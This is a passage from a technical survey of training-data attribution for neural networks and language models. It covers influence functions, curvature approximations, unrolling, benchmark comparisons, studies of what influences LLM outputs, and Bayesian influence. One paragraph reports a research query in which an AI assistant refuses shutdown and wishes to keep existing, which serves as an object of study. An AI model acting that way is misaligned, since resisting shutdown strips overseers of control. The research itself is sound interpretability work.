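In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) turned leave-one-out retraining into an influence estimate in five steps and measured how much the network's outputs changed at each step.

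1. Start retraining from the trained parameters instead of random ones.
2. Penalise movement away from those parameters, which is what damping amounts to.
3. Replace the training loss with one for which the current model is already optimal, so that unfinished training has no effect.
4. Approximate the result with a straight line, as in the derivation.
5. Solve for the inverse Hessian only approximately.

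In neural networks, most of the disagreement came from the first three steps, which change the quantity that the method estimates. The last two steps introduce errors in estimating that quantity, but these errors were usually at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues call the quantity defined by the first three steps the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

In words, the PBRF is what happens if someone takes the finished model and makes it worse at one training example while disturbing everything else as little as possible. The new parameters minimise

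(average change in outputs on the training data) − (1/n)L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²,

where θₛ are the current parameters. The first term measures each change in output by its Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss exceeds a straight-line forecast from the current output. For squared error, this is half the squared distance between the new output and the old one. For cross-entropy, the first term has the same effect as training the model on its own current predictions. The current model is therefore the best possible one for the first and last terms together, whether or not training had finished.

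The example with four numbers shows why this helps. Suppose training had stopped at θ = 3. If we remove 10 and train to the end, θ moves to 2, a change of −1. But training to the end on all four numbers would have moved θ to 4, so the change of −1 combines −2 from the removal with +1 from the extra training. The PBRF without damping minimises ½(θ − 3)² − ⅛(θ − 10)², which gives θ ≈ 0.67. This is a change of about −2.33, which is closer to the removal's effect of −2.

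Bae and colleagues then removed one random MNIST training example at a time and compared influence estimates with the change in test loss under three procedures. The entries are rank correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
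| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

They conclude that influence functions estimate something other than what people had assumed, and are not inherently fragile. The table supports this, although each entry rests on only about 20 removals. It also conflicts with a check by Basu and colleagues, which found that retraining from scratch and from the trained parameters gave similar results.

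Someone looking for mislabelled examples, or for the data to which an existing model is most sensitive, may prefer the PBRF to retraining because it excludes the effects of extra training. A developer deciding which documents to drop before the next pretraining run needs the result of retraining from scratch, which the PBRF doesn't describe. In the table, influence estimates have almost no correlation with that result. Some of the mismatch may be random variation between training runs, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue, so the table doesn't show that influence functions would fail to predict the average effect of removing a large group of examples.

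Many users download a finished model and can't repeat its training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose a standard for this case. The user trains the model further, once on all the data and once without the example being studied, and averages the difference between the two results over several random orders of the data. This measures how sensitive the finished model is to the example, which may differ from how much the example contributed to the model's original training.

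The PBRF has since become a standard for judging influence estimates. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it instead of retraining to evaluate estimates of group influence. A method that does well on this test approximates the PBRF well, but it may still predict the results of retraining poorly.

### Leaving out the curvature

Even the iterative solver is too slow for large language models, especially with many queries. The simplest alternative replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. The score is then the dot product of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient. TracIn, a well-known version, sums these dot products over several training checkpoints.

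Including the inverse Hessian can reverse a ranking of training examples. Suppose the loss has curvature 4 along one parameter and 0.25 along another, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Without the inverse Hessian, a training example with gradient (2, 0) scores 2 and one with gradient (0, 1) scores 1. With it, they score 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/0.25 = 4. Koh and Liang saw the effect in a logistic regression trained to distinguish ones from sevens. Many training images of sevens made the model worse at recognising a test image of a seven, but without the Hessian they all appeared to help, because pixel values are never negative. *Steering by Influence* (2026) similarly finds that the curvature correction gives more weight to influence specific to a concept than to directions that disturb the whole model.

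But the correction doesn't always help. Wei and colleagues show that gradient similarity and influence functions both approximate further training. On tabular, image and text data, gradient similarity could match the effects of a short period of further training well, but it matched them less well as training continued. Influence functions matched them more steadily, but never as well as gradient similarity at its best.

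Training examples with large gradients can dominate the ranking, whether or not the score accounts for curvature. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore scale every gradient to the same length. This prevents a few outliers from ranking at the top for every query, but the score no longer estimates the size of an example's effect.

### Approximating the curvature

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the curvature of each layer separately. The gradient for a weight is the product of two numbers, the input the weight receives and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For each pair of weights, the exact calculation averages the product of all four numbers. K-FAC averages the product of the two inputs and the product of the two output gradients separately, then multiplies the averages. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a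 matrix of a trillion entries with two matrices of a million each, which a computer can easily invert.

K-FAC therefore ignores interactions between layers and any dependence between inputs and gradients. Suppose a layer has one weight, and its input a and output gradient g are (2, 0) on one example and (0, 2) on another. The weight's gradient ag is zero on both, so the exact average of a²g² is 0, but K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of g², both 2, and gets 4. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures the curvature along each one, which would give the correct 0 here. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the first application to large language models, used EK-FAC with damping. K-FAC needs one pass over the training data and EK-FAC needs two. Sindlinger and colleagues found that the extra pass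 did not clearly improve attribution, so they used K-FAC.

TrackStar avoids second derivatives. It compresses each gradient to a shorter list of numbers, then computes the gradients' autocorrelation matrix, the average of ggᵀ, where g is now the whole compressed gradient. It uses the inverse of this matrix in place of the inverse Hessian, which gives less weight to directions that are common to many gradients. Fitting the matrix takes one pass over the data. However, the matrix measures the size of gradients, which can differ from curvature. In the four-number example, the gradients at θ = 4 are 3, 2, 1 and −6, so their average square is 12.5, while the Hessian is 1. With a single parameter this only rescales the scores, but with many parameters the error can differ between directions and change the ranking. TrackStar also divides the matrix into blocks and ignores correlations between them.

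TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, replaces the trained network with its linear approximation before applying the formula. The parameter gradients then become fixed input features, as in neural tangent kernel theory, and classification reduces to logistic regression, for which the estimates are usually accurate. To make the calculation feasible, TRAK projects each gradient onto a few thousand random directions, which roughly preserves dot products. With 4,096 directions, the matrix to invert has about 17 million entries, regardless of the network's size.

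TRAK takes the gradients at the trained parameters, so its kernel reflects features the network has already learned. It can't represent how removing data would change the learning of those features, which matters most in rich training. TRAK also usually averages its scores over several separately trained models, which reduces the noise from any single training run but requires training more models.

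### Differentiating through training

All of these methods start from a finished model. A more direct approach is to differentiate the training procedure itself, a technique called unrolling. Let the weight of example z be 1 + ε, and let uₖ be the derivative of the parameters at step k with respect to ε. For gradient descent on batches of size B, a step that includes z gives

uₖ₊₁ = (I − ηHₖ)uₖ − (η/B)∇L(z, θₖ).

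If the step doesn't include z, the last term is absent. Each step that trains on z therefore adds to its effect, and every later step changes that effect according to the curvature at that step. This derivation doesn't require a minimum, a unique solution or an invertible Hessian.

In the four-number example, suppose training starts at θ = 0 and uses all the numbers in each step, with η = 0.5. The estimated effect of removing 10 is −1.25 after one step and about −1.69 after three, and then it approaches −1.5, the influence function's value. Unrolling and influence functions agree once training has converged, but only unrolling estimates the effect at earlier steps.

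Plain unrolling uses a lot of memory because it needs the parameters from every training step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, a method that uses less. SOURCE divides training into a few segments, treats the gradients and the Hessian as statistically constant within each, and approximates the curvature with EK-FAC. In the paper's experiments, it needed only six checkpoints. SOURCE loses any variation within a segment, but it can handle pretraining followed by fine-tuning, whereas ordinary influence functions assume that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets. Bae, Lin and colleagues report that SOURCE predicted the effects of removing groups of examples better than existing methods, especially for models trained in stages or stopped before convergence.

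*MAGIC* attributes the behaviour of one specific model by differentiating through that model's whole training run, without assuming constant segments. It therefore has to repeat the backward calculation for each new query. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC and SOURCE out of their evaluation because neither scales well to many queries.

### Scores on the same task

A linear datamodeling score depends on the model, the data and the size of the subsets, so scores from different papers aren't comparable. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods on the same tasks and introduces a new one.

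STRIDE uses no parameter gradients for attribution. It learns a small adjustment to the frozen model's outputs for each of several hundred overlapping subsets of the training data. Each adjustment is computed from the model's internal activity and improves predictions on its subset while leaving other predictions nearly unchanged. STRIDE then applies each adjustment to the query, records the change in loss, and fits a datamodel to these changes. In the largest case, it recovers weights for 11.4 million examples from 1,000 subsets, which is possible in theory if only about 50 examples matter. Dagli and colleagues say that the adjustments reproduce the effects of retraining on each subset, but the fitting procedure uses no retrained models.

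The pretraining column below is for a model with 897 million parameters. The others are for a 500-million-parameter model fine-tuned on four instruction datasets.

| Method | Pretraining | Alpaca | Tulu | FLAN | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.086 | 0.072 | 0.052 | 0.025 | 0.249 |
| TracIn | – | 0.092 | 0.108 | 0.148 | 0.106 |
| LESS | – | 0.096 | 0.130 | 0.164 | 0.256 |
| LoGRA | 0.114 | 0.069 | 0.102 | 0.133 | 0.248 |
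| DSDM | – | 0.122 | 0.143 | 0.197 | 0.259 |
| AirRep | 0.144 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.211 | 0.461 |
| STRIDE | 0.160 | 0.243 | 0.161 | 0.193 | 0.400 |

TF-IDF compares texts by their words and doesn't use the model. TracIn and LESS use gradient similarity, LoGRA applies the influence formula to compressed gradients, and DSDM is related to TRAK. AirRep trains a text encoder to predict influence. The comparison doesn't include K-FAC, EK-FAC, TrackStar, TRAK itself, SOURCE or MAGIC, so it can't show how they rank.

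All the scores are low. For a 1.38-billion-parameter model, STRIDE averaged 0.167, with a standard deviation of 0.131. GTE, a general-purpose text encoder, scored 0.128, above LoGRA's 0.114. LoGRA corrects for curvature and TracIn doesn't, but LoGRA did worse on three of the four fine-tuning datasets. The higher scores on SafeRLHF come from only five subsets, too few to rank reliably. The linear datamodeling score also favors STRIDE, because it assumes that the effects of subsets are additive, and STRIDE's training includes a penalty that makes them so.

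STRIDE's clearer advantage is speed. On one graphics processor, it took 9.9 hours for the largest model, compared with an estimated 52 hours for LoGRA and 116 for AirRep.

A higher score also made little difference when Dagli and colleagues used the methods to choose training data. For each of 66 FLAN tasks, they fine-tuned a new model on the 1,000 examples that a method ranked highest out of 100,000. Random examples gave an average accuracy of 43.0, measured by word overlap with the correct answers. AirRep and STRIDE both reached 49.7, and LoGRA reached 49.9. TF-IDF reached 49.5, although its linear datamodeling score on the same dataset was only 0.025.

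## What influence functions find in language models

To find out what kind of training text influences a language model's output, researchers read the passages that a method ranks highest for a query. They check whether these passages share the query's words, state the relevant fact or demonstrate the same kind of reasoning. A linear datamodeling score doesn't provide this information, because it measures only how well the method predicts the results of retraining.

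### Shared words and shared themes

Roger Grosse and others, most of them at Anthropic, first applied influence functions to models with billions of parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They used four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For each query, which consisted of a prompt and a completion, they estimated how much each of at least 10 million 512-token training sequences had raised the probability of the completion. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of the sequence to the training data would multiply that probability by about 2.7.

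Later papers cite this work as showing both that influence follows surface features of the text and that it becomes more abstract in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues make both of these opposite claims in one article, and each is true of some of the original results. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For the smallest model, all of the top 20 sequences shared short strings of words with the query and little else. One was a news report about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top two sequences shared a theme with the query but few words. The first was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the second was about a man close to death in a desert.

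Other queries gave similar results. For a word problem about selling clips, the most influential sequences for the smallest model included a court case about the clips on an elevator, while those for the largest included a worked calculation of how many friends people have on average. For a Python search function whose variables Grosse and colleagues had renamed A, B and C, a top sequence for the smallest model just repeated those letters, while one for the largest was the same algorithm in Java. When they translated two queries into Korean and Turkish, the most influential English sequences lost nearly all their influence on the smallest model but kept more of it on the larger ones.

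Simple facts were an exception. For a query stating that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index, even the smallest model's most influential training sequences included the information needed to complete the sentence.

Much of this evidence consists of selected examples, and the Java program ranked only third. Grosse and colleagues also set aside sequences whose influence came from a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They don't know whether such sequences reflect errors in the method or real influence. They validated their estimates against the proximal Bregman response function rather than against retraining. The examples are still good evidence that the estimates reflect more than shared words, since word overlap can't explain why a Java program ranks highly for an obfuscated Python function.

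No single training sequence had much influence. In the largest model, influence scores above 0.1 were rare. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues conclude that typical outputs don't come from memorising a few passages.

### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model that solves a maths problem is retrieving the solution from its training data. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions, and for each question they ranked 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens) by influence. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or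 a simple equation, and they chose only tasks that the model solved at least 80% of the time.

They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. For reasoning questions, they also counted the answer as found if separate documents together contained all the steps.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
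| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

Ruis and colleagues describe the factual answers as turning up relatively often, while Sindlinger and colleagues cite the same figures as a sign of weakness. The top 500 is one in 10,000 of the documents in the sample. If ten documents contained an answer, a random ranking would put one of them in the top 500 about 0.1% of the time, so the method clearly does better than chance. But a developer looking for the source of a particular answer would often not find it there. The larger model's figure may be lower because its questions were more obscure (one asked what year a certain library opened).

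The figures for reasoning are low even though the sample contained some of the answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a partial search found documents that had the answer to a step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but ranked below the top 500. The documents that ranked highly often described a method. Documents that explain how to calculate a slope, in code or in a formula, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger.

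A document's influence on one slope question predicted its influence on other slope questions with different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation. To check whether similar wording caused the correlation among slope questions, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning. The correlation mostly disappeared for these questions. However, the researchers found that the layout of the reasoning steps explained some of the original correlation.

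We would expect this pattern if the models had learned a procedure. A model that knows the slope formula needn't depend on any one worked example, just as a network that adds using waves doesn't depend on any one sum in its training set. However, the result applies to easy problems that the models could already solve reliably, and the sample was only a small part of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents that the sample missed, but they consider this unlikely for subtracting and multiplying small numbers. The correlations between questions support their view.

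Code was heavily overrepresented among the most influential documents for reasoning. It was also overrepresented at the bottom of the ranking, among documents that made the models' solutions less likely. Code therefore seems to have a strong effect on mathematical reasoning, but adding more of it may not always help.

### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, avoided the sampling problem by searching a whole pretraining corpus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages with about 160 billion tokens. They used TrackStar to rank every passage by its estimated influence on the correct answer for each of 5,415 facts, such as the country a college is in.

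They compared it with BM25, a search formula that takes no account of the model. BM25 scores a document by adding up a contribution from each query word that it contains. Rare words have a larger weight, and repeating a word adds less each time. In a document of average length, a word that occurs f times contributes

weight × f/(f + k),

where k is a constant. With k = 1.2, a common choice, one occurrence gives 45% of the word's weight and five give 81%. Longer documents get a larger k, so a match in them counts for less. Word order makes no difference.

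Chang and colleagues evaluated each ranking in two ways. First, they had another language model judge whether the top passages stated the fact. Its judgments were wrong about one time in eight when checked by hand. Second, to test whether the passages influenced the model being studied, they trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten passages separately and averaged the changes in the probability of the correct answer.

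| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Mean reciprocal rank | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko (text encoder) | 82.6% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | 0.003 | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 39.3% | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

The reciprocal rank is 1 if the first supporting passage is at the top of the list, ½ if it is second, and so on. The gradient cosine is the dot product of gradients scaled to the same length. BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer about two and a half times as much as training on BM25's. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences already labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52%, compared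 with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices.

The second measure favours gradient methods, because a gradient dot product approximates the effect of one small training step. Even so, the plain dot product came last. The measure tests the finished model, so it doesn't show what a passage contributed during the original training.

One reason a passage can state a fact and still have little influence on the answer is that the model may already predict the fact well. If the model gives the correct next token probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is p − 1. The size of this gradient is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the token contributes fifty times less. Chang and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why supporting passages were less common in the top ten for the most frequent facts. A gradient taken at the end of training can therefore miss the passages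 that originally taught the model the fact.

Word order is another reason. The sentence "Paris is the capital of France" trains a model to produce "France" after "Paris", but a question about the capital of France requires the reverse. Grosse and colleagues found that a sequence had a substantial influence only when the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the completion. BM25 ignores word order, so it would rank the sentence equally highly either way.

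A passage can also support an answer without stating it. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and TrackStar's top passage was a biography of a different man called Alemayehu. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from the name. For a question about a writer's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. In 62% of cases, at least one of the top ten passages mentioned at least part of the correct answer. Such a mention could make the model more likely to give that answer to any question of the same type.

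Some of the mismatch is error. For a query about the city where Cadillac was formed, the top passage advertised a podcast about games and comics. A passage's gradient is a sum over all its tokens, so long or repetitive text can get a high score from many small coincidences. But Chang and colleagues found relatively few completely irrelevant passages, and TrackStar's results on the second measure would be hard to explain if most of its choices were noise.

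The gap between the two kinds of ranking shrank as models grew and trained on more tokens, because TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often. This agrees with the finding that larger models' top sequences are more relevant to the query. BM25 is still better for finding a citation for an answer, but there is reason to prefer TrackStar for changing the answer.

TrackStar also found possible sources for 28.5% of the model's answers that were marked wrong. These passages supported the answer, often because it was correct in another sense. For example, the model said that Ricky Gervais was an actor, but the answer key had "comedian".

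### Removing a property and checking the ranking

These studies had no independent way to establish which passages a model had learned from. Sindlinger and colleagues addressed this by training one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a particular property, such as a grammatical construction. If only the first model handled a test sentence correctly, they took the removed sentences as the source of the ability and checked whether influence functions ranked them highly.

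The models used the architecture of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Each test paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and a model passed if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the grammatical pairs. With the largest corpus, removing sentences that contained negative polarity items (words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation) lowered accuracy on them from 86% to 54%. For word order in certain questions, known as wh-islands, accuracy fell from 58.7% to 44.5%. The exception was sentences that combine "there are" with words such as "few" and "all". Models trained on the larger corpora stayed above chance on these after filtering, perhaps because the filter missed some examples.

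Sindlinger and colleagues also used the pairs to separate a property from the rest of a sentence. Suppose a training sentence has influence 0.30 on "The boy hurt himself" and 0.28 on "The boy hurt herself". Most of this influence is unrelated to the choice of pronoun, since the difference is only 0.02. Another sentence with influences of 0.12 and 0.05 has a difference of 0.07, so it ranks higher. The table gives the share of the top ten training sentences, ranked by this difference, that had the property, using the best of three influence methods. It covers the models trained on the two largest corpora, 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus (a collection of openly licensed text) and 4.8 billion of Wikipedia.

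| Property | Example pair | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Lower |
| Wh-islands | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
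| Facts, Common Corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 26% | Lower |

BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives, but that test is easy for it because the two test sentences differ only in the pronoun, so a sentence that contains "himself" automatically ranks highly. The same effect explains why BM25 did badly on facts here, although it did well in the test by Chang and colleagues. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels the word "Paris", so BM25 searches only for "France". When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct statement alone, BM25 improved substantially, so the two results on facts are compatible.

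Outside such experiments, a user has an answer to explain but no wrong answer to compare it with, and may not know whether the answer is right. Using only the correct sentence instead of the pair made little difference for existential "there", wh-islands and facts, but the influence methods needed both sentences for reflexives and negative polarity items.

Many of the other sentences in the top ten were relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. A negated sentence without "anymore" could also help with "I'm not playing anymore". The rest of the list may therefore have been useful even where the figure in the table is low, but nobody has removed these indirectly related sentences and retrained the model to check.

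Of the three methods, K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity, which does not correct for curvature, was consistently the weakest.

### Why facts are harder to trace

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that named both entities, such as Paris and France, and sentences that named only one if that entity was fairly rare. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three wordings. Among facts with at least ten supporting sentences, accuracy fell by just 3.7 points with Common Corpus (from 18.8% to 15.1%) and 3.2 points with Wikipedia (from 20.5% to 17.3%).

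These small net losses are the result of larger changes in both directions. The full Common Corpus model answered correctly on about 113 of the 601 supported facts, and the filtered model failed on 52 of those. Since the total fell by only about 22, the filtered model must have gained around 30 others. The filtered Wikipedia model lost 261 of the roughly 660 facts that the full model got right, and gained roughly 160. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that some gains came from weaker competition between answers, since a model trained on fewer mentions of Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic.

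The comparison used only one model of each kind, however, and the two models saw their data in different orders. Some of the gains and losses may be the usual variation between training runs. If so, some of the facts used to test the influence methods did not depend on the removed sentences, and even a perfect method would score below 100%.

The filtered models also kept more than half of the facts the full models knew. They may have learned these facts from statements the filter missed or from indirect evidence, as in the filtering experiments on grammar.

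The top-ranked sentences fit the second explanation. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. Single mentions are far more common in the corpus, and a model can learn from them which answers are likely in general. A few percent of the top sentences expressed the same relation for a different answer, such as the capital of Germany when the query was about France.

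Some of the single mentions probably ranked highly because the method scales every gradient to the same length. This gives more weight to a name in a very short text, where the name is nearly the whole text. About 22% of the top sentences had no finite verb (for example, "Buenos Aires, October 23."). Without the scaling, Chang and colleagues often retrieved long, irrelevant passages, so scaling replaces a bias towards long texts with one towards short texts.

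The ranking still does far better than chance. If a fact had 50 supporting sentences among the 5 million scored, ten sentences picked at random would include one of them about once in 10,000 tries. But the models were small, and results from larger ones suggest that the proportion of fact-stating passages would rise with model size. Nobody has yet tested this with filtered corpora and larger models.

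### Influence on a concept

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in approximating the curvature and fine-tuning that may not have converged. Their main objection, however, is that influence functions are defined to estimate a change in the parameters, which need not produce a corresponding change in behaviour.

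Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, address a related problem. A single test answer contains many details unrelated to the behaviour someone wants to explain. In their example, a fine-tuned model recommends a weapon to a user who wants revenge, but its answer also mentions identity checks, privacy and speech laws. When they grouped the training examples that ordinary influence functions identified as influential, the themes included legal terms, tax relief and restaurants.

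Their method, Concept Influence, replaces the loss on the test answer with the model's activity along a direction v that represents the behaviour, such as a persona vector for "evil". If a(x) is the activity of one layer on a test input x, the quantity to explain is c(x) = v · a(x), and the influence of a training example z on it is

−∇c(x) · H⁻¹∇L(z).

For the revenge query, the main themes became slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

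Two simplifications and an approximation turn this formula into the persona-vector score. Replacing H with the identity gives −v · M∇ₐL(z), where ∇ₐL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's activity. The matrix M compares the parameter gradients of that activity on x and on z, much as the neural tangent kernel does for outputs. Also replacing M with the identity leaves −v · ∇ₐL(z), which measures whether training on z would push the activity along v. Kowal and colleagues approximate this push by the difference in activity that the persona-vector score measures. A cruder version, Vector Filter, uses only the activity on the training response, so the model doesn't have to generate its own response.

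To compare the methods, they fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on datasets in which half the examples were harmless and the other half contained abnormal opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code or mistaken maths solutions. They ranked the examples, removed the highest or lowest, trained again and had another model score how evil or sycophantic the answers were. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset and for both traits. A model trained on the full insecure-code mixture scored about 1 out of 100 for evil, while one trained on just the top-ranked examples scored about ten times as high.

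Concept Influence was more accurate than ordinary influence functions but no faster. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161 for ordinary influence functions, not counting the time to fit the curvature. The persona-vector score took 142 seconds and Vector Filter took 57, about 20 times as fast as either gradient method. Both fast methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with harmful opinions and medical advice. When the data were mistaken maths solutions and the trait was evil, the persona-vector score became less reliable and Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. This may be because setting M to the identity discards information about how a change learned on one kind of input carries over to another.

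Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a set of real conversations written by people, about 2–3% of them toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all the English conversations raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Vector Filter gave the best result. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data it ranked safest produced the same conversation score with an evil score of 0.8. Vector Filter scores each response on its own, so it is better suited to openly toxic text. Relying on it would be riskier for data such as the maths mistakes, where the harmful examples don't look evil.

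## Estimating influence by sampling nearby models

The influence function requires inverting the Hessian, but a neural network's Hessian usually can't be inverted, and damping it or using the Gauss-Newton matrix gives only a substitute for the inverse. Singular learning theory, which studies such models, has led to a different method, which samples many slightly altered copies of the trained model and checks whether the copies that do worse on a training example also do worse on the query.

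### Many settings, one function

Many settings of a network's parameters compute the same function. In a single mode of the deep linear network, only the product of the two weights matters. In any fully connected network, two units in the same hidden layer can swap places, along with their weights, without changing the output. If a unit's output weights are zero, its input weights can have any value. Statisticians call models with such redundancies singular. Classical statistics often excludes them because it assumes the loss near the best setting is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The loss of a singular model has flat valleys instead, so its Hessian has no inverse.

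Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes these valleys by their volume. Take all the settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast their volume shrinks as ε does:

λ = −log₂(volume within ε/2 ÷ volume within ε), as ε approaches zero.

With one parameter and a loss of θ², the settings with loss at most ε form an interval of length 2√ε. Halving ε divides this length by √2, so λ = ½. With a loss of θ⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ = ¼. The second derivative of θ⁴ is zero at θ = 0, as it is for a completely flat loss, so the Hessian there is the same for both. The learning coefficient differs, because it is zero for the flat loss. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2. The mode with two weights has λ = ½ instead of 1, because moving along the valley doesn't change the loss.

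*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes λ as the number of additional bits needed to specify a parameter setting half as far from the truth. A solution with a low λ is simple in that it leaves many parameters free to vary.

The theory uses λ to predict which solution is more probable under Bayesian learning. Bayesian learning assigns each parameter setting a posterior probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(−total loss). After n examples, the region around a minimum with average loss L has a posterior probability roughly proportional to e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). If two solutions fit equally well and have λ values of 3 and 4, the simpler one (λ = 3) is about 1,000 times as probable after 1,000 examples.

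Now suppose the complex solution's average loss is 0.001 lower than the simpler one's. The simpler solution is still favored by about 370 to 1 after 1,000 examples, but after 20,000 the complex one is favored by about 24,000 to 1. Marty and colleagues' ideal compressor also switches to more complex features as the amount of data grows.

### Replacing the inverse Hessian with a covariance

The posterior also gives a formula for influence. Give each training example i a weight wᵢ, normally 1, so that the posterior is proportional to

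prior(θ) × exp(−Σ wᵢℓᵢ(θ)),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The expected value of a measurement m, written E[m], is a ratio. Its numerator is the integral of m times this expression, and its denominator, Z, is the integral of the expression alone. Differentiating with respect to wᵢ brings down a factor of −ℓᵢ, so the numerator changes at the rate −Z × E[mℓᵢ] and the denominator at the rate −Z × E[ℓᵢ]. The quotient rule then gives

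dE[m]/dwᵢ = −E[mℓᵢ] + E[m]E[ℓᵢ] = −Cov(m, ℓᵢ).

This is the Bayesian influence function. Removing an example lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted change in m is Cov(m, ℓᵢ). The formula doesn't contain a Hessian or require training to have reached a minimum.

For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the total loss is 2(θ − 4)² plus a constant. With a flat prior, the posterior is a bell curve centred on 4 with variance ¼. If u = θ − 4, the loss on the number 10 is ½(u − 6)² = ½u² − 6u + 18. The covariance of u with u² is zero by symmetry, so Cov(θ, ℓ) = −6 × ¼ = −1.5. The predicted change in the mean from removing 10 is −1.5, the same as the classical estimate, while the true change is −2. Both methods extrapolate linearly from the example's current weight in the loss, so sampling doesn't remove this error.

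The two estimates differ slightly when the measurement is curved. If m is the loss on a new number, 5, the classical formula predicts an increase of 1.5 from removing 10, while the covariance is 1.5 + 1/32, with the extra 1/32 coming from the curvature of the two losses. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that for regular models the classical formula is the leading term of the Bayesian one and dominates as the dataset grows. Neural networks aren't regular, so the proof doesn't cover them.

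### Sampling near the trained model

Nobody can sample the whole posterior of a large network, and someone who wants to explain a particular model may not want to. Kreer and colleagues therefore restrict sampling to the neighbourhood of the trained parameters θ̂. They use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. Each step is

new θ = θ − (ε/2) × [nβ × batch gradient + γ(θ − θ̂)] + random noise of variance ε,

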